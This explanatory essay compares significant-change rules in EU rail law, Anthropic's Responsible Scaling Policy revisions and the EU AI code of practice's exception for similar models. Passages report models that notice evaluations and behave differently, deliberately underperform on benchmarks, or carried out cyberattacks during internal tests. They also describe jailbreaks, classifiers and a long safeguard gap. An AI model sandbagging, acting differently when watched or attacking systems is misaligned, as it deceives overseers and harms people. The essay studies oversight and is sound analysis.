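The company decides for itself whether a change is significant, and no independent assessor has to check a decision that it is not. Deciding that a change is significant requires the company to spend time and money. Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, a review for the EU's rail agency, found that companies were classifying almost all changes as non-significant just to avoid the formal process and the assessor. They classified 2–5% of changes as significant. Some companies also feared that an assessor would expose their internal problems, despite the assessor's duty of confidentiality.

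Most changes to a railway may well be minor, so the percentage alone proves little. The poor documentation is better evidence. Jovicic found that companies' justifications for deciding a change was not significant were usually very poor or absent, and that many companies treated the duty to keep adequate documentation as a "permission to do nothing". Different people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change. Companies had particular trouble applying the six criteria to operational and organisational changes, and classified nearly all of them as non-significant. Some national authorities did not check at all how companies used the method. Poor records also weaken the additionality criterion, because a company will struggle to add up changes it never properly described.

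The survey behind these findings was small and somewhat one-sided. The agency consulted 115 organisations and heard from 38. Of those, 21 were assessment bodies, which have an interest in more changes being classed as significant. The agency did not survey the railway companies directly. But 12 national safety authorities also replied, and when the agency presented the results to authorities and assessors, some thought they were too favourable to the big companies. Michiels and Spanhoff, writing for the same agency after it had issued more than 200 safety certificates, judged that the conclusions still mostly held.

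Companies that run the full process can also be careless with it. According to Jovicic, they tend to use a well-known code whenever one exists, and often forget to check that it is relevant to the hazard or, when they use a reference system, that the old system would still qualify for approval. These checks justify relying on earlier experience, and skipping them can also lead to worse safety measures, such as burdensome operating restrictions where a better design could have prevented the hazard.

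A more basic problem with the test, as Michiels and Spanhoff observe, is that a company cannot properly show that a safety-related change is non-significant without first assessing its risks, which is the work a "no" is supposed to save. They suggest using the same risk assessment process more generally, not just for significant changes, and deciding separately when to involve an assessor, perhaps once a year or once during the life of a safety certificate. A company would then gain much less from a "no". They also suggest clearer guidance on the six criteria. They think a matrix might make decisions more uniform, but advise against specific numerical thresholds, which companies could misinterpret or misapply.

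### The revision

The EU has not yet adopted a revised regulation. In February 2026 the Commission presented a draft mandate for the rail agency to review this and other safety methods. It proposed giving the agency two years for the review and wanted to improve and simplify the existing rules without starting again, according to a Swedish ministry's report on the meeting (Landsbygds- och infrastrukturdepartementet, *Rapport möte nr 108 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet inom järnväg*, 2026). The member states' committee backed the mandate by consensus on 24 June, according to the ministry's next report, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026).

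The agency is to propose clearer definitions of significant and non-significant changes, clarify how the method applies to operational and organisational changes, and examine the assessors' role. If the agency takes the full two years, new rules are unlikely before the second half of 2028. Member states may not agree on how much judgement to leave to companies. At the February meeting, one wanted the EU to harmonise the frequency tables and thresholds used in risk assessment instead of leaving them to operators and national authorities.

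## Anthropic's policy: from lists of controls to arguments

Europe's railways have sorted changes under roughly the same rule since 2013, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in less than three years. The RSP, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, the RSP was the first such framework published by an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. The early RSP consisted largely of codified standards, while the current one relies mostly on risk arguments.

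### Levels and lists

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of controls. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's controls in place before a model reached that level.

Anthropic also fixed in advance how it would test its models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes several of these early rules:

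- The company repeated its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or after three months of other improvements.
- It was to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do.
- The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that they would give a warning well before a larger model became dangerous.
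- The board approved the tests beforehand.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tasks for measuring autonomy without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques did not allow it to predict such a buffer with confidence.

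Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had done at most minimal harm to safety, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking. The first shortfall shows why a codified standard is useful, since anyone with the dates could see that the tests were late. The last is a better argument for flexibility, because Anthropic had written a rule that required a measurement nobody knew how to make.

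### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic dropped the board-approved tests, the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer. Instead, it had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. The company explained that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

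The first version of the policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic came to think that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify such safeguards, so it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

Anthropic also made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. For ASL-3, the first level above the safeguards then in use, it specified the result that safeguards had to achieve instead of detailed technical measures. Staff would write up the evidence in capability reports and safeguards reports, a process partly inspired by safety cases.

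Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. For about 16 months, then, Anthropic combined risk arguments with a commitment to stop training or deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

### The ASL-3 activation

The affirmative case had practical consequences in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Under a rule requiring proof of dangerous ability, the safeguards would not have been activated. HSE reasons in a similar way about chemicals that might cause cancer.

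Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards the previous October. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). To protect the weights, it planned measures such as requiring several people to authorise access. Although the requirement now specified an outcome, Anthropic ended up with a fairly concrete set of controls.

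Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement eight days before applying it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by one of a few employees. That argument is plausible, but a company that writes its own requirements, unlike a train operator subject to European law, can change them just before it has to meet them.

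Another threshold required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

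### Version 3

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each capability threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic lists some measures that such an argument will probably need, but a developer can make the case another way.

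In an appendix, the company explains that specifying the controls for future levels of ability had proved "overly rigid". It kept the term ASL only for safeguards that already exist. The lists for the highest levels had never been finished, which limited how much the change removed. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had reserved places in the old policy for ASL-4 safeguards without ever clearly defining them.

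Anthropic still needs thresholds to decide when a strong argument is due, and these have been no easier to write. Version 3.0 set the one for automated research at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 settled on progress. In version 3.4, from July, the threshold is met if either of two things happens:

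- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate observed without it, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the speed-up.

The second condition requires two normal years of progress in one, which is much more than double a normal year's gain. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times. Two such years in one would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI only prevented a slowdown, because there would then be less reason to expect further acceleration. The company concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

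### The present sorting rule

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It sets out the evidence and reasoning on how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Each report covers all models on public release and some that only staff can use. Anthropic does not write one for every release, and it may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Version 3.4 treats individual decisions as follows:

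| Situation | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|
| It releases a model that is not significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public | No separate analysis under the policy; the next Risk Report covers the model |
| It releases a model that is significantly more capable than all of those | Publish an analysis of that model's risks |
| It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
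| A comparison with the risks from other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Have the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the Risk Report |
| A Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits important information | Have at least one outside organisation review it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

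Anthropic's policy still includes one list of controls. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those of ASL-3. These include the classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security measures. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection does not weaken. As in the offshore industry, good practice is the minimum, and a risk argument is needed as well.

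"Significantly more capable" serves the same purpose as "significant" in European rail law, but Anthropic gives no criteria for it and no outside assessor checks the answer. Comparing a new model with the last one analysed gives some protection against gradual drift. If Anthropic made five small improvements to a model and had analysed only the original, it would have to compare the fifth version with the original. However, an analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, also counts. If each update had its own analysis, Anthropic would compare each version only with the one before and might never find a significant difference. The regular Risk Report would still cover the final version, though perhaps months after its release.

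For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is riskier, and staff may have been using it for some time by then. The argument can therefore come after the deployment it is meant to justify. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable.

### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report revealed an unreleased model, called only Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff already used it heavily to write software and generate training data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it. A sorting rule that applied only to public releases would not have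 covered Model 2.

The part on misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, is built much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides it into eight claims, here in paraphrase:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely.
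4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

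The sixth claim is noticeably weaker than the fifth, so Anthropic could not rely on its safeguards if a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third claim, which has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic thinks the experiments and the training study make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

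Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they do not all fail together. The engineers on the corroding gas platform assumed that their inspection and their restraint would not fail together. In Anthropic's argument, a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the experience with earlier models and the tests of the new ones. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument and concedes that models may notice evaluations more often than it believes.

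The argument is mostly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers the other models in about a page. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Meeting a list of required controls would not have revealed this change in confidence.

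Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model took 24 minutes and found the section honest and broadly faithful to what the company believed. It also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed, because a mechanism for excluding certain data from training had failed repeatedly. That criticism is much more useful than the favourable verdict, since Mythos 5 was one of the two models whose trustworthiness was in question.

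### A gap in the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that part of its minimum protection had been missing. From May 2025, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. It also stopped the system from logging the classifiers' warnings. According to Clubic, the gap lasted 11 months and involved about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that recruited the contractors did not screen them well enough to stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

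Anthropic later had another model search the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests and found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Still, the company raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it now thought other such gaps were more likely.

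Anthropic had given the "very low" rating in February, while the classifiers were still off for these users. A risk argument depends on its factual premises, and a routine check against a list could have tested this one, that the classifiers were running on every platform.

### Outside reviewers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. It reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk (METR, 2026). It reviewed two sections of the August report on different terms.

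Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

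SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged in August that AI progress had not yet doubled in speed, though with less confidence than before. For the other review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI.

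Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

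Within days the company seems to have changed its position. By 10 November it had revised its share filing from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated AI development to saying it "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays an account from CASRAI, a research-administration body. If so, any Risk Report on such a model must now have outside review when its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether that is the case.

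These reviews are decent evidence in favor of written arguments, because METR could dispute particular conclusions once Anthropic had set out its reasoning. The reviews also show how much a reviewer's access matters, since someone who read only the public report would have had little chance of noticing that it understated the acceleration.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's first reason is that nobody can measure dangerous abilities well enough to write detailed rules for them. The company had hoped that its thresholds would help people agree on how risky models were, but thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that this did not happen, and that the disagreement was particularly marked in biology. The same problem arose with automated research. Anthropic rewrote that threshold repeatedly within five months, and afterwards it still took an outside team with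 internal data to question whether the models had crossed it.

The second reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to install very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund think this incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Rail companies behave similarly when they classify almost every change as non-significant.

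Third, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a post. Williams and Freund report that he called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and argued that the highest level of security, enough to resist the most capable states, is not currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation unlikely. According to thezvi, Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, now considers the strategy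 of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

### The dispute over version 3

Most critics object to the loss of the pause commitment. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, whereas admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and justifying deployment anyway will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

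The old commitment had an exception, however, in a 2023 footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. In 2024 the company widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather it admit this than retain a promise it would not keep. They had a rather negative view of version 3 at first but became more positive after studying it.

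Thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but says the company broke promises people had relied on. The exception is only a partial defence, because Anthropic let many people believe the commitment was binding. In a companion post, thezvi adds that Anthropic can amend the policy at any time and that the policy depends on flexible arguments, so readers have to trust the company. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

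Anthropic also assesses much of its own work. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who take part in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company achieved this in October 2026, nearly three months early, based on its own comparison. A third party reviews the company roughly once a year, but only checks whether it followed its main procedures. European railways complain of much the same limit in their assessors' reports. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist for broader review. Williams and Freund answer that it could help to create them by committing to use them.

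Anthropic acknowledges that different companies' arguments are hard to compare. To address this in the long term, it wants outside bodies, ideally with government backing, to decide which developers must provide an argument and which arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund noted in early 2026 that the company was doing less to bring about such regulation than its own reasoning implied it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined legislation for frontier developers.

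Techkoll reports that on 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement in which well-known figures condemned Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to potential investors as a competitive advantage. A month earlier, another critic, Nathan Calvin, had listed the dropped commitments among his complaints about Anthropic. By thezvi's account, Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology heavily. Those decisions are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved so far, but they do not bind it in a harder case, as the old commitment was meant to do.

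### Two changes in one revision

Version 3 replaced lists with arguments and dropped unilateral commitments, and the debate often treats these as one change. A company can make either without the other, as Anthropic's own policies show:

| | Anthropic acts regardless of competitors | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Specified level of protection** | ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4, meant to stop states from stealing model weights |
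| **Argument** | The affirmative case required in 2024 and 2025, subject to the exception for reckless competitors | The "strong argument" in version 3 |

The difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities supports the move from lists to arguments, but it does not explain why Anthropic should stop promising to act on the result. The collective action problem is a reason to make promises conditional on what competitors do, and it would apply equally to a promise to install a fixed list of controls. The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed comes from the burden that crossing it brings. Anthropic would have had that incentive whether the next step was a list or an argument, and it has weakened mainly because the burden is now smaller.

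The objections divide in a similar way. Arguments are hard to compare and depend on expert judgement, but a company could reduce both problems with better reviewers and more open evidence. The loss of the pause commitment is a separate objection, which critics could have raised even if Anthropic had kept every list. Self-grading came from neither change, since Anthropic ran and judged its own tests from the beginning, but it matters more when Anthropic is judging an argument.

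Dropping the commitment changed what happens when the argument fails. Under version 2, if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, it was supposed to stop, unless it invoked the exception. Under version 3 it must still publish its reasoning, but it may conclude that the risk is high and that the benefits justify going ahead. It has promised to delay only in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the automated-research threshold. If its argument relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too, it needs the approval of its board and trust. By contrast, an offshore operator whose safety case HSE rejects cannot go ahead by pointing out that other operators run the same risk.

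## The EU code of practice: a lighter path for models like those already assessed

Anthropic has signed a European code of practice that, unlike its own policy, it cannot amend. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, a developer must produce a risk argument before it releases one of the most advanced models in the EU. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, the developer may skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders. European rail law uses reference systems in much the same way.

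### Whom the chapter covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

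Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance with these duties by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the Safety and Security chapter, acknowledge in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

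In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. If the threshold stays where it is, the lighter path will matter much more, because many of those models will resemble ones already assessed.

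### The full process

A signatory first writes a safety framework. Then, before placing a model on the market, it goes through four steps:

1. *Identify the risks.* Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.
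2. *Analyse them.* For each risk, the developer gathers background evidence, tests the model, traces the routes to harm, and estimates probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The testers must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could. For most tests, they should have at least 20 working days. Qualified independent outsiders must test the model too.
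3. *Accept or reject them.* The developer compares the results with measurable levels of risk that it has defined in its framework. It must leave a safety margin in case the testers missed an ability or a safeguard fails. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and start again from the first step.
4. *Report.* The developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report justifies accepting the risk and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

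The third step is stricter than version 3 of Anthropic's policy because a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. The signatory writes the criteria itself, however. Some frameworks contain clauses that let a developer proceed if a competitor has deployed a possibly unsafe model. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office insisted that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

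After release, the developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or new tools, has materially undermined the justification. If the change is deliberate, the developer must repeat the full process and finish the update before users get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. Smaller changes need only lighter tests, which can be automated, at points the developer has chosen in advance.

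### Fixed requirements and a moving one

Parts of the chapter are codified standards. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report that it was involved in a death. The developer must also encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security or use another measure that protects them equally well.

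The requirements for testing are much more open. Evaluations, risk models and estimates must be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the state of the art as the forefront beyond that. A developer that tests as its competitors do could therefore fall short. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The minimum is often higher than in the offshore industry, where good practice is enough, and it rises as research advances, without anyone amending the text.

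This keeps the chapter from going out of date, but it makes the codified standard much less attractive, because a developer cannot know in advance what will be enough. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters deliberately left out fixed performance indicators, told companies not to expect any in the final version and sharpened the reporting duties instead.

The chapter's requirements are firmer where other industries have more experience. For instance, it describes how to divide responsibility for risk among a company's board, executives and auditors, and a company that adopts this division is presumed to comply with that part. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has since added a detailed checklist. Nobody could yet write an equally reliable checklist for testing whether a model would escape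 human control.

### Similarly safe or safer models

To use the exception, a developer first needs a "safe reference model". A model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report in the AI Office's hands.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The drafters assume this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
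- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- *Scenarios.* After identifying the risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- *Scores.* On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must also be state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
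- *Known differences.* The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer compares one version of the new model with one version of the reference model separately for each risk, so the new model can qualify for the lighter path on manipulation but not on cyberattacks. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

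| Duty | Normally | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outsiders evaluate the model for the full process | Required, unless an early and genuine search finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required for that risk |
| The developer updates the Model Report every six months | Required for its most capable models | Not required if the exception covers every identified risk |
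| The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report | Required where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| The developer publishes a summary of its framework | Required on the same condition | Not required if the exception covers all its models |

The developer must still identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, monitor the model and write a Model Report, which now must also justify the comparison with the model already assessed. It therefore still needs its own risk argument and can't just follow a codified standard. The exception mostly spares the developer outside scrutiny, on the assumption that outsiders would learn little from examining nearly the same model twice.

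### An invented example

Suppose a company has put a large chatbot model, Heron, through the full process. It then trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, to imitate Heron's answers. Mini has the same safeguards as Heron and can also reply only in text, but it costs much less to run. On a written test about finding security flaws, Heron scores 61% and Mini 44%. The company finds similar gaps on its other benchmarks and can't think of any new way Mini could cause harm.

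For most risks this is a strong comparison, because the company knows both models thoroughly and Mini is weaker. The company still has to check that Mini refuses dangerous requests as reliably as Heron does, because a model trained to imitate another can pick up its knowledge without all of its caution. If Mini's low price attracts ten times as many users, a slight tendency to manipulate could do more harm in total, even though Mini is no more persuasive than Heron.

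A month later, the company gives Mini a command line and an internet connection, and lets it work for hours unattended. The weights haven't changed, so Mini would still score 44% on the written test. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the comparison still held.

| Risk | Mini as a chatbot | Mini with the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Holds: lower scores and no new scenario | Breaks: Mini can carry out an attack that it could previously only describe |
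| Loss of control | Holds | Breaks: Mini can take many steps before anyone looks |
| Chemical and biological harm | Holds if Mini refuses as reliably as Heron | Doubtful: Mini could now run specialist design software |
| Harmful manipulation | Probably holds, but the company should consider how many people will use it | Doubtful: Mini could now contact people and post online |

The company must therefore update its Model Report and repeat the full process before launching the tools. It needs outside evaluators at least for cyberattacks and loss of control, and for the two doubtful risks unless it can make a convincing case. If the company had already assessed a version of Heron with the same tools, that version could be the reference model, and Mini might well qualify again.

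### How the comparison can go wrong

Benchmarks are a weak basis for the comparison. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), found that they "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" on their own. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release (2026). A new model could therefore underperform on the test and match the reference model's score. If both models answer almost every question correctly, equal scores provide little evidence about which is more dangerous.

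Scores are only one of the exception's three conditions, and the developer must run the benchmarks under the same general rules as its other evaluations, which include minimising the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. These requirements are a reasonable answer to the charge that the exception relies on benchmarks alone, but the last condition covers only differences the developer knows about and increases in risk it can foresee. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to find an unknown difference, and the exception removes the duty to involve them.

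Small steps can also add up if a developer calls every gain minor and compares each version only with the one before. A reference model released after the chapter's publication must have completed the full process, so a version that used the exception should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. This keeps the point of comparison fixed, much as the additionality criterion does in rail law. But the code does not explicitly rule out a chain of exceptions, and a developer could argue that its model completed every part of the process that applied to it.

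The exemption for older reference models is harder to defend. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so an old model can serve as a reference without having been fully assessed. The developer only needs to have no reasonable grounds to doubt the model's safety, whereas rail law requires a reference system to have proved safe. The practical danger is probably modest and shrinking, since a new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is well behind the frontier.

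A reference model can also lose its status, perhaps because someone discovers a dangerous ability in it. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the two models share the flaw, though the developer still has a general duty to act on unacceptable risks.

Developers must know the reference model well, which mostly limits them to comparisons with their own models. A company seldom knows how a competitor trained a model or which safeguards surround it, so a newcomer gets no lighter path for its first model, even if that model is no more capable than several that competitors have sold for a year. This favours established companies, but the safety reason is sound, because two models with equal scores can have very different safeguards. DeepSeek's rule, by contrast, allows comparisons with other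 companies' models.

The code does allow such a comparison for security. It exempts developers from protecting a model's weights if anyone can download a more capable model. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable one, so the missing information about safeguards matters less.

The drafters defend lighter treatment in general by arguing that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The chairs' statement on the final text covers scope, staffing and future updates, but not the exception.

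### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective measures and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some of them, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The exception removes duties in two of those areas, so a developer that had relied on it would presumably have had to justify doing so in its reply.

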